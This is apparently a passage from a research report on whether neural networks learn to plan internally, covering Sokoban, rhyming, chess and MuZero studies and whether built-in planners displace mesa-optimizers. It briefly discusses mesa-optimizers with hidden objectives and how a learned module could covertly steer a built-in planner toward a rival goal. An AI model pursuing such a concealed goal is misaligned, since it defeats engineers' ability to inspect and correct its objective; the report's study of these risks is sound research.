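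Several results suggest that the circles give the network time to plan. Most circles occurred in the first few moves, and the readable plan was worse than usual when a circle began. The plan then improved faster during circles than at other times. When researchers made the player wait for six moves at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also retrained the network with an option to stand still, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. Standing still replaced much of the circling, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same.

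Waiting helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels that the network solved only after waiting, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early when it did not wait.

The same researchers trained a ResNet, an image-processing network that keeps no memory between moves. A probe could still read its future box moves with an F1 score of 84.5%, where F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and 100% is perfect. The DRC scored 86.4%, though on harder levels. The ResNet's plan improved through the early and middle layers within a single pass, but it didn't improve over further moves, and the network couldn't use a pause. Although the ResNet had more than twice as many parameters as the DRC, it solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels after two billion moves of training, compared with the DRC's 76.6%.

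A network without recurrence can therefore represent a plan but can't keep refining it from move to move. This matters for perception modules, many of which process each image in a single pass. However, the ResNet's readable plan doesn't show that the network compares alternatives. The ResNet was also rewarded during training for solving Sokoban, and a perception module's labels would not reward that.

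### How the network builds a route

Probes and interventions can locate a plan, but they don't show how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of this process by reading the weights directly. They found that 59 of the DRC's 96 channels hold parts of the plan. Each channel is a grid with one number per square. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means a box reaching that square will go right.

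They tested this by erasing the state the channels carried over from the previous tick. Erasing it in all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing it in the other 37 channels cut the share by 10.5%. Erasing it in 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

The network builds a route by marking a few squares next to each box and target in its early layers, then extending these marks with small grids of weights called kernels. One kernel copies activity in a "right" channel one square to the right, which is where a box pushed right would land. Another extends a route backwards from a target, and others let a route turn a corner. Together, the kernels encode where each move leads, which is part of a world model.

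Walls produce negative numbers, which stop routes from passing through the walls. The kernels that extend routes also carry these negative numbers back along a blocked route, erasing its last few squares so another route can take over. If two routes from the same square are both open, each suppresses the other and only the stronger one remains active. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

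Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found the same kinds of kernels and the same competition between routes in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

### Planning or shortcuts?

A sceptic can accept all these measurements and still deny that the network plans, arguing that training instead produced many shortcuts, each linking a pattern on the board to a good move. Future moves would then be readable because the patterns largely determine them, and extra time would help because complicated patterns take longer to recognize.

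The weights are the hardest evidence to explain on this account. The same kernels operate on every square, and together they can build a route through a layout that was not in the training data. They extend the route step by step, which also explains why longer routes need more ticks.

Results on unfamiliar levels are more mixed. The DRC trained only on 10-by-10 boards, counting the outer wall. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its final layers so it could accept other sizes, and it solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. It also solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones however much time it had, whereas a complete search procedure would have solved them. Taufeeque and colleagues later multiplied the weights of the route-extending kernels by 1.4, and the network solved a 40-by-40 level. That suggests the method was already general but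 failed on large levels because activity became too weak along long routes.

The network seems to choose between routes using a rule of thumb, without adding up the steps in each. It usually picks the shorter route because that route connects a box to its target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose the longer of two. It also prefers straight lines and slightly favors some directions over others.

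The studies disagree about what to call this. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't search in the sense of generating several plans, evaluating them and selecting the best. They had looked for a number representing a plan's value and found none. The 2025 study interprets the strength of activity along a route as such a value and describes the network as a mesa-optimizer.

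The DRC proposes routes, eliminates those that fail and chooses among the rest, which is a crude form of planning. It is less clear that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer, because a mesa-optimizer must represent an objective inside the network. Activity in the path channels rises for routes that reach a target and falls for blocked ones. Whether this counts as representing an objective or only as following a procedure that tends to find routes depends partly on how the terms are defined.

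Sokoban was also unusually favourable to planning, because success requires it and the DRC's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet and in an agent playing a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic network in a generic environment would learn to plan. Chess networks add some evidence of look-ahead, although some of them learned from games played with an external search program.

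### Rhymes in language models

A language model writes one token at a time. Rhyming verse is a convenient test of whether it plans further ahead, because a line that must rhyme is easier to write if the writer chooses the rhyming word first.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku a line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They found activity representing "rabbit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also inserted activity representing "rabbit" or "green" while the model wrote 25 other poems. The line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases, usually with different wording leading up to it.

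Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why testing for planning requires interventions. A probe could easily predict the future output of a model that always counts in even numbers, but such a model doesn't need to plan. They therefore require that a model's internal representation of a future word cause the model both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that fit it (backward planning). If a model already represents "Austin" after "The capital of Texas", that isn't backward planning, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was.

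Choosing between "a" and "an" is a small test of planning because the choice depends on the next word. A model completing a sentence about someone who handles financial records should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. All of them got "a" right more than 80% of the time, but only the largest did as well with "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a".

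The researchers used transcoders to look inside the models. Transcoders are auxiliary models that re-express a layer's calculation as many features, with few active at once and each ideally representing one concept. The circuits contained features for "accountant" before the model chose the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely where the model had been wrong. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models favour anyway.

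This result could still come from a shortcut in which the "accountant" feature directly favours "an" because the two words often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the feature while holding all the others fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through other features, including some that promote a particular article. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but they consider this unlikely because they saw similar behaviour when the model had to choose between "is" and "are" before a number.

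The article test requires a model to look only one word past the next and doesn't require it to compare alternatives, so it is evidence of look-ahead but not of planning in the stricter sense. In rhyming couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they seldom planned far ahead. When Hanna and Ameisen pushed the models towards chosen words in prose, both forward and backward planning increased with model size, and forward planning developed faster.

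Other results differ on how common planned rhymes are. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 machine-written couplets and found signs of the coming rhyme at the line break. Within the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model had a clear signal there.

In September 2026, *Planning or Improvisation?* applied the type of intervention Anthropic had used to open models and found that changes at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. It also found no excess of rhyme-related features there. Its method starts from features that help to write the rhyming word, so it would miss a plan stored in some other form.

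These findings can all be correct, because a probe may detect a rhyme at the line break even if the model doesn't use the information stored at that position. Claude 3.5 Haiku may also differ from the open models, and outside researchers can't inspect it. There is fairly good evidence that language models anticipate words and adjust earlier ones to fit, but only Anthropic's study clearly found a model building a whole line around a rhyme chosen at the line break.

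This gives limited support to Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that learning to predict text produces mechanisms for planning. Planning a rhyme one line ahead is very different from pursuing a long-term aim. The Qwen-3 models in the main experiments had also been trained to follow instructions, so prediction alone may not explain what they learned.

### A world model that can be recovered from behaviour

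In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, one can reconstruct a model of its environment from its choices, without examining its internal activity.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes must stay constant. The agent sees the complete state, chooses actions deterministically, and accepts any goal that is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then taking a particular action in another, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth $n$ is the largest number of steps in a sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

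Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state, and $\hat P$ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. Then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model. The relative error can still be large for rare events, so an imperfect agent may know little about them.

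The proof uses an agent's choices to infer how its environment behaves. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes. An agent can satisfy its goal in two ways. It can press a green button and then see the door open at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or press a red button and then see it open more than $k$ times. With $k = 6$, red is the better choice, with a 65% chance of success. With $k = 7$, green is better, with a 62% chance. A competent agent therefore switches from red to green when $k$ goes from 6 to 7, and an observer can infer from the switch that the door opens about 70% of the time.

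An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need a model of its environment. Richens and colleagues prove that if such an agent is optimal, its choices contain no information about the environment's transition probabilities.

They also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

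*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state. For agents that act at random, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half. The door example suggests why. An agent that tosses a coin to choose a button succeeds half the time whatever the value of $k$, so it always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes also shows that goals offering a choice between only two sequences are enough to recover a model.

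Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they prove a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their proof requires good performance on only $n$ of the composite goals, which an agent could in principle achieve with a table listing the right action for each goal and situation. An observer could recover the door's probability from that table even though the agent never predicted anything. A table covering every possible goal would be enormous, so a capable network plausibly computes its choices some other way, but the theorem doesn't show how.

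The theorem is also about a complete agent that receives goals and takes actions. In a robot with separate modules, the recovered model could come from the assigned world model, a duplicate inside the perception module, or both, and an engineer couldn't tell which from the robot's choices alone.

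## Whether a built-in planner stops planning elsewhere

The Sokoban network had no built-in planner, so it could get the benefits of planning only by learning to plan. Designers who want to keep planning out of the learned parts of a system could try building in a planner. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) propose this in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* as one way to make mesa-optimizers less likely. The designers would write the search procedure, and the learned part would supply only the objective. The stronger the built-in search, the less the learned part would gain by searching too. Hubinger and colleagues give Monte Carlo tree search as an example and claim only that it "might decrease the benefit of mesa-optimizers".

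Two commenters under Vendrov's post disagreed about this idea. One doubted that a system with an optimizer would face pressure to build another, and the other replied that every module gains from optimizing something. Both can be right if the two optimizers do different work, since a built-in planner can at most replace search that would have done the same job. A planner that searches over routes makes it less useful for the perception module to search over routes too, but the module may still work better if it searches over interpretations of a blurry image.

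### How much search a network should do itself

Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when training favours a network that searches. They measure search in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has $P$ bits to spend. The finished network does $x$ bits of search of its own whenever it faces a situation, and training must spend $f(x)$ bits to produce a network that can do this. Training spreads the rest over $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs completely different behaviour. The total for each situation is

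$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

They assume that training selects the $x$ that maximizes this total, subject to $f(x)$ being at most $P$. The network applies all of its own search to the situation at hand, while the training effort is divided by $N$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $f(x) = x^2$ and $P = 10{,}000$. The slope of the total is $1 - 2x/N$, so the best $x$ is $N/2$, or 100 if $N/2$ is larger, because the search ability uses the whole budget at $x = 100$.

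| Kinds of situation, $N$ | Best inner search, $x$ | Total per situation | Total without inner search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 400 | 100 | 100 | 25 |

With 10 kinds of situation, inner search barely changes the total, but with 200 it doubles it. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that varied environments favour mesa-optimizers. They acknowledge that the model rests on many questionable assumptions, including that a general search procedure is about equally hard to build however varied the environment is.

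They did not put built-in search into this model, but it takes only one more term. If the designers supply $s$ bits of search, the total becomes

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x + s$$

The new term doesn't contain $x$, so it doesn't change the best $x$. With 100 kinds of situation, the best $x$ is 50 bits whether the built-in planner supplies no bits or a thousand. The toy model therefore gives a reason to expect inner search in varied environments, but no reason to expect a built-in planner to reduce it. Every bit in this model is equally valuable, so getting many bits from one source doesn't make bits from another less valuable.

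### When one search replaces another

Two further assumptions would make the built-in planner displace inner search. Extra search must be worth less when there is already a lot of it, and inner search must cost something. Suppose that search is worth the logarithm of its total amount and that each unit of inner search costs 0.02. Training then maximizes

$$\ln(s + x) - 0.02x$$

The slope is $1/(s+x) - 0.02$, which reaches zero when $s + x = 50$, so the best $x$ is $50 - s$. A network with no built-in planner does 50 units of its own search, a network with 30 built-in units does 20, and a network with 50 or more built-in units does none.

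Without the penalty on inner search, a little more inner search would always improve the score, so a strong planner would weaken the incentive for it but not remove it. In a real network, the penalty could come from layers that can't do other work while they search, or from a limit on running time. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to discourage mesa-optimizers. They expect a penalty on the length of the network's description to encourage them, because a search procedure is a compact way to specify complicated behaviour.

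The formula also assumes that the two kinds of search can stand in for each other. This was true in the two-door example, where a planner with a map and a full search left perception's path-finding with nothing to add. But one kind of search can also make the other more productive. If their values multiply, training maximizes

$$\ln(sx) - 0.02x$$

Because $\ln(sx) = \ln s + \ln x$, the slope is $1/x - 0.02$, and the best amount of inner search $x$ is 50 for any positive amount of built-in search $s$. If the formula is changed slightly to $\ln(1 + sx) - 0.02x$, the built-in planner increases inner search. Inner search is then worthless when $s$ is zero, and the best $x$ is 40 when $s$ is 0.1 and 49 when $s$ is 1.

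In game-playing programs, the benefits of a network's ability to anticipate and of the built-in search may be closer to multiplying than to adding. In many of these programs, the network suggests which moves to search first, so a network that anticipates more makes the search more productive.

### A chess network that imitates a search

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its network has a policy head, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value head, which predicts the result of the game. A Monte Carlo tree search uses both, spending more visits on moves that have a high probability and on moves that lead to positions with a good predicted result. The engine plays the move with the most visits.

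Training then adjusts the policy head to match the search. If the search visited move $m$ a total of $n(m)$ times and the network gave it probability $p(m)$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_m \frac{n(m)}{\sum_{m'} n(m')} \log p(m)$$

The loss is lowest when the probability the network gives each move equals that move's share of the search's visits. Training a fast model to reproduce the output of a slower procedure is called distillation, and LeCun's actor would use it to compile planning into a reactive policy. In Leela, distillation trains the network to reach in one pass the conclusion that the search reached by examining many positions. The network could do that by looking ahead internally or by using memorized patterns.

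In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested the policy network for look-ahead with the external search switched off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that this network solves and a smaller version doesn't. Each puzzle has one winning line of play, in which the third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

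They used activation patching. They made a small change to the board that altered the network's preferred move, ran the network on the changed board, and copied its activity at one square in one layer into a run on the original board. If that activity matters to the choice, the winning move's probability falls. Copying the activity at the third move's destination in layer 10 reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the changed one and the first and third moves' destinations averaged 0.55.

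One attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues zeroed the one number that controls this connection, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. This lowered the log-odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Zeroing all 4,095 other connections in the head had a much smaller effect.

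Other heads link squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In puzzles with longer winning lines, Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information about what that piece could do after the third move. This reduced the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of those puzzles. A probe could also predict the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random parameters.

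These results are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult positions. But Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead was likely and followed only one line of play in each, so they did not test whether the network compares alternatives.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined 609 puzzles in which the network gave roughly equal probability to two first moves, each starting a different line. Disrupting the network's activity at the destination square of one line's third move often made it more likely to start the other line. This is consistent with the network weighing the two lines against each other.

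Cruz also studied about 2,200 puzzles with winning lines of seven moves. A probe still predicted the seventh move's destination better than it did from a random network, although its accuracy was low. Some heads treated the third, fifth and seventh moves alike, which suggests a general procedure. But the results varied greatly with the type of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues singled out was most important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, especially when checkmate was near. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

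### Winning moves that the last layers discard

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the middle layers favoured the winning move, but the last layers replaced it with a safer one. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", as they call them, along with 23,601 puzzles of similar difficulty that the network solved.

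They repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles and found that look-ahead worked much as usual. The effects were somewhat smaller, and probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. They then changed the activity in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of change raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%.

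When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. If these positions had come up in training, the loss would have pushed the network towards the winning move. This counts against the idea that the last layers leave sharp tactics to the external search, which would be a form of the displacement that Hubinger and colleagues hoped for. Sandmann and colleagues think that safe moves were usually right in training and that the network's preference for them carried over to rare positions where they were wrong.

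Built-in search didn't stop Leela's network from learning to look ahead. It may have caused this, because the network learned from the search's results.

### Why Leela can't settle the question

A controlled test would involve training two identical networks, one in a system with search and one in a system without it, and measuring look-ahead in both. Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues all lacked such a pair.

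Leela also uses search differently from the proposal. Hubinger and colleagues had in mind a search that would leave the learned part with less to do. Leela's policy head receives a loss for its own output, before any search has improved it. During training, the search sets the policy head's target but doesn't reduce the work the policy head has to do, and a stronger search would probably set a harder target. Jenner and colleagues explain that the network in these studies learned from records of searches that used an earlier model, so it wasn't even part of the search it learned from.

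Most chess networks that play without search learned from something that searches, so they are an imperfect control. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes "searchless" networks that reached grandmaster level after training on positions annotated by Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that searches. Other networks learned only from records of games, but the players in those games presumably looked ahead too. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) rates BT4, a newer Leela network, at grandmaster level without search, but BT4 was also trained with tree search and self-play.

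*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) argues that imitating a search is poor preparation for playing without one, and describes further training that takes a released Leela network beyond imitation. Measuring the network's look-ahead before and after such training could show whether the training changes it. This wouldn't replace testing a network that had never learned from search, because the first stage of training might already have established the look-ahead.

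Bush and colleagues found planning in a network that had learned without built-in search. So networks can learn to anticipate future moves with or without built-in search, but nobody can compare how much they do so, because the two studies used different games, kinds of network and measurements.

### What search contributes to MuZero

Removing search from an agent at different stages gives more controlled evidence about what the search does. Researchers have done this with MuZero, a DeepMind agent introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). Like AlphaZero, MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, but it learns its own world model.

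An encoder turns observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers with no assigned meaning. A world model predicts the next hidden state and the reward for each action. A third network estimates a policy and a value from a hidden state, and the search uses both to decide which actions to explore.

All three networks train together. For a sequence of $K$ imagined steps, the loss is

$$\ell = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[\ell^r_k + \ell^v_k + \ell^p_k\right]$$

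The three terms measure errors in the predicted reward, value and policy. The policy target is again the outcome of the search. The policy error passes back into the encoder and the world model, so training rewards both for representing whatever helps predict the planner's choice. Here the built-in planner creates an incentive for look-ahead in modules meant for other tasks. A stop-gradient could keep the policy error out of these modules, but training on the value error would still reward them for anticipating what follows.

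*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* gives the designers' reason for training the parts together. When the representation, world model and planner are separate, the agent can't adapt the first two for planning, so errors in the model may compound during the search.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which search improves the training targets and training improves later search. That fits the case in which search by the built-in planner and search elsewhere in the system make each other more useful.

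In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed the search from different parts of the loop on eight tasks, including Sokoban, Go on a small board, Atari games and the control of simulated bodies. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full agent 100%.

| Where the agent uses tree search | Median score |
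|---|---|
| Nowhere (its model looks one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

An agent trained with search but tested without it kept about 90% of its score, so most of what the search contributed was stored in the network's parameters. The search had improved both the training targets and the data, since an agent that acts well encounters more useful situations. Even in Sokoban and Go, an agent trained with only a two-step search performed reasonably well.

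Search during the final test helped mainly in Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. The drop in Go performance without search could mean that the network learned to do less itself because search was available. It could equally mean that Go is too hard for this network to play well in one pass, however it is trained.

These scores can't show whether the network looks ahead, because Hamrick and colleagues compared performance and did not examine internal activity. A network that had learned good reactive habits from the search would also have kept most of its score.

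Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MuZero's Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Performance collapsed, even when the new search used an exact simulator in place of the learned world model. They suggest that the value estimates were unreliable for actions the policy rarely takes. Monte Carlo tree search mostly avoids those actions because it follows the policy's suggestions. Like the learned parts in the work of Karkus and colleagues, MuZero's had adapted to one particular planner, so engineers couldn't just swap in another.

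### Taking the guide away

The closest thing to a controlled comparison varied the help given to the search and kept the search itself throughout. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, trained AlphaZero-style agents to play Go and Gomoku, a game in which the first player to line up five stones wins. During training, some agents had a tactical guide, a set of handwritten rules that picked out moves such as blocking an opponent's row before it reached five. The guide acted only on the first step of the search, and the network never received its output.

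In each of three runs, the agents trained with and without the guide started from the same parameters. Li and colleagues then tested how often each agent found a necessary defensive move, with the guide switched on or off. The figures for guided training come from the version where the guide limited the search to the moves it selected.

| Game | Trained without guide, tested without | Trained with guide, tested without | Trained with guide, tested with |
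|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku | 13.8% | 26.3% | 100% |
| Go | 0.6% | 33.8% | 99.6% |

When the guide was removed, agents trained with it did better in both games than agents trained without it. They should have done worse if the guide had relieved the network of the need to learn defence. The network learned about as much from a milder guide that only made the recommended moves more likely as from one that ruled out all other moves.

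The agents still depended on the guide for most of their skill, however, as the last column shows. They had also learned mainly to recognize familiar patterns. In a separate test, guided training improved defence by 17.3 percentage points on the kinds of pattern the agents had trained on, but by only 1.3 points on new kinds. Every agent used tree search both in training and in the test, so the experiment doesn't show how tree search itself affects look-ahead in the network.

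The driving planner of Wang and colleagues gave the opposite result. Without its forecasts, it did worse than a planner that had never had any. This may be because the driving planner received the forecasts as an input, and training scored the route it chose with their help, whereas the game-playing network never received the guide's advice and had to imitate the search that the guide had improved. Training may put less pressure on a module to learn a skill when a helper assists with its task, and more when the module has to imitate the helper. This is a guess, because the driving planner may have done worse only because its inputs were unfamiliar once the forecasts were removed.

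Developers have deliberately trained language models on the output of search. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes a model that learned from search trees written out as text. It could then write out a search without an outside program to control it.

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a comparison of small models that learned to find paths through mazes. Some were trained on complete records of A*, a standard search algorithm, and others only on the finished paths. The models trained on search records did much better at every scale of training. This shows that a network can learn from a search procedure. Both groups had to solve the mazes without calling one, so the comparison doesn't test whether access to one would make that learning unnecessary.

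Sandmann and colleagues see a similar process in the training of reasoning models. Developers sample several chains of reasoning for a problem, check the final answers, and train the model to make the successful chains more likely. Training thus builds the results of one search into the model that guides later searches.

### An objective that engineers can find

Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument for hard-coded optimization that doesn't depend on displacement. Designers who write the search themselves know where it gets its objective, so they can specify that part of the system or train it directly, which they can't do with a mesa-optimizer.

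Hubinger and colleagues suggest combining a strong built-in search with a model that learns only to predict the reward. Training then favours accurate predictions of reward, even where inaccurate ones would produce better behaviour. This applies the separate training of modules, described earlier, to the objective.

In one of their examples, an agent learns to find doors in mazes, and every door in training is red. Its behaviour in training would be the same whether it learned to go to doors or to red things. If a separate reward model scores what the agent reaches, engineers can show that model a blue door and a red wall and compare the scores. Checking a mesa-optimizer would be harder, because they would have to build new mazes and watch what it does, or search its internal activity for the objective.

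The reward model could still have learned the wrong rule. Hubinger and colleagues note that training data don't determine the objective in unfamiliar situations, and engineers will find a mistake only if they think to test for it. A commenter on Vendrov's post objected that a learned cost function is a neural network like any other, so people may not understand what it measures. Engineers who know where the objective is can test it separately, but they may still not understand it.

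The argument also assumes that no other part of the system is optimizing for something different. Sandmann and colleagues compared the ratings from Leela's separate value head with the policy head's choices. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the winning move above the position after the policy head's move, so anyone who inspected only the value head would have expected the engine to win.

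The engine's move depends on how much it searches. If it examines a single position, it plays the policy head's first choice. With enough search, the value estimates outweigh the policy head and the engine finds most of the forgotten moves, but the last layer's preference for safe moves makes this take longer. A network that planned towards another goal could influence a built-in planner in the same way, by giving a low probability to moves that the planner would otherwise choose. Sandmann and colleagues found a preference for safe moves, which is much simpler than a rival goal.

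Engineers could look for such an influence by giving every move the same starting probability and checking whether the planner's choices change. This test would require much more search, as well as value estimates that are accurate for moves the policy rarely makes. MuZero's estimates apparently were not accurate for those moves.

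## Supplying memory and tools from outside during training

Leela's network also learned from its search, so the chess results can't show what a network learns when it can use an outside skill without being taught it. Factual memory is easier to study because researchers can give a language model a database during training, then remove it and count how many facts the model can still recall.

### A language model with a fact database

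Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, did this with small models trained on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They treated a fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, and August 15, 1769.

GPT-4o first marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and a second model filtered out lookups that were badly formed or unpredictable from the preceding words. A third model, trained on the remaining examples, marked the whole corpus, which produced a database of 54.6 million facts.

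In the marked text, each lookup comes just before the fact it supplies. For example, "Napoleon was born on" is followed by a marker that opens the lookup, the entity, a separator, the relation, a marker that requests the value, the value, and a closing marker. The original sentence then continues with the same date. When the finished model runs, it writes the query itself. A program pauses the model at the request marker, searches the database for the entry closest in meaning, and inserts its value, or the word "unknown" if nothing is close enough.

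The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t \in \mathcal{I}} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ contains every token except the inserted value and the closing marker. If the inserted value counted, training would push the model to predict the date straight after requesting it, which usually requires having memorized it. Leaving the value out means that training rewards a correct query instead. The date in the original sentence still counts, but by then the model has just read it and can copy it.

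Zhao and colleagues trained four models with 124 million to 382 million parameters. For each one, they also trained a matching standard model on the same text, but without lookups. In one test, a model completes short statements that are missing a fact, and its answer counts as correct if the right word is among the first five it writes.

| Parameters | Standard model | Database model, database removed | Database model, database available |
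|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 41.2% | 32.0% | 54.6% |
| 176 million | 46.3% | 34.9% | 54.1% |
| 355 million | 44.9% | 36.4% | 58.7% |
| 382 million | 52.0% | 38.5% | 58.1% |

Without the database, these models scored 8.5 to 13.5 points below the standard ones, which suggests that they had stored fewer facts. Zhao and colleagues say the drop supports their claim that the model retrieves factual answers instead of memorizing them. But the models still got about three quarters as many answers right as the standard ones, or slightly more, so the database replaced only part of what they would have memorized.

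Some of the remaining answers are easy to guess, since few words can follow "is an Indian" in a sentence about a person. The model also learned some facts in the ordinary way, because the filter left them unmarked. If the corpus mentions a fact ten times and the filter misses one mention, the model still sees the fact eight times without a lookup, because training makes eight passes over the corpus. Each time, training rewards the model for recalling the fact.

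The drop could also overstate the displacement. Like the driving planner that lost its forecasts, a model trained with a database may do badly without one simply because the situation is unfamiliar. A second test measured the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supported. With the database removed, the two smallest models scored slightly higher than their standard counterparts, and the two largest scored lower. All eight scores were below 15%, so this test provides little evidence about what the models had stored.

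An experiment on forgetting provides better evidence. Zhao and colleagues took an existing model with a billion parameters, taught it the lookup format, and trained it on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, all of which GPT-4o had marked. They then deleted the database entries for 5% of this set. In a statistical test, the resulting model did not differ significantly from one that had never seen the deleted material, and the model's other abilities were unaffected. The model could not have learned facts about invented people elsewhere, so its parameters probably held little of what the database supplied, though the test could have missed a small remainder.

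The largest database model also wrote more accurate biographies than the standard model, scoring 31.9% compared with 14.0%. Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0%. The database models matched the standard ones on five general language tests and predicted Wikipedia text better, even when Zhao and colleagues counted the writing of queries against them.

A database added after training can help without displacing anything, because the parameters don't change. When Zhao and colleagues gave retrieved Wikipedia passages to an off-the-shelf model with 355 million parameters, its score on the missing-fact test rose from 28.4% to 75.8%.

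### A lookup table inside the network

The Chinese company DeepSeek put a memory inside the network itself. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) start by observing that language models use several layers to recognize familiar phrases. In an example from earlier work, a model represents only "Wales" in its first layers and takes about six layers to represent "Diana, Princess of Wales".

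The Engram module replaces some of this work with a table. It converts the last two tokens of the text, and separately the last three, into addresses in the table and retrieves the numbers stored there. The network compares these numbers with its current activity to compute a gate between 0 and 1. It multiplies the retrieved numbers by the gate, so an entry that doesn't fit the context has little effect, and adds the result to its activity.

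Unlike Zhao and colleagues' database, Engram's table holds learned numbers, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. Engram is therefore a module with an assigned job inside a jointly trained system, and only its structure keeps it to that job. It receives only a few tokens at a time, so it can't do much more than recognize short phrases.

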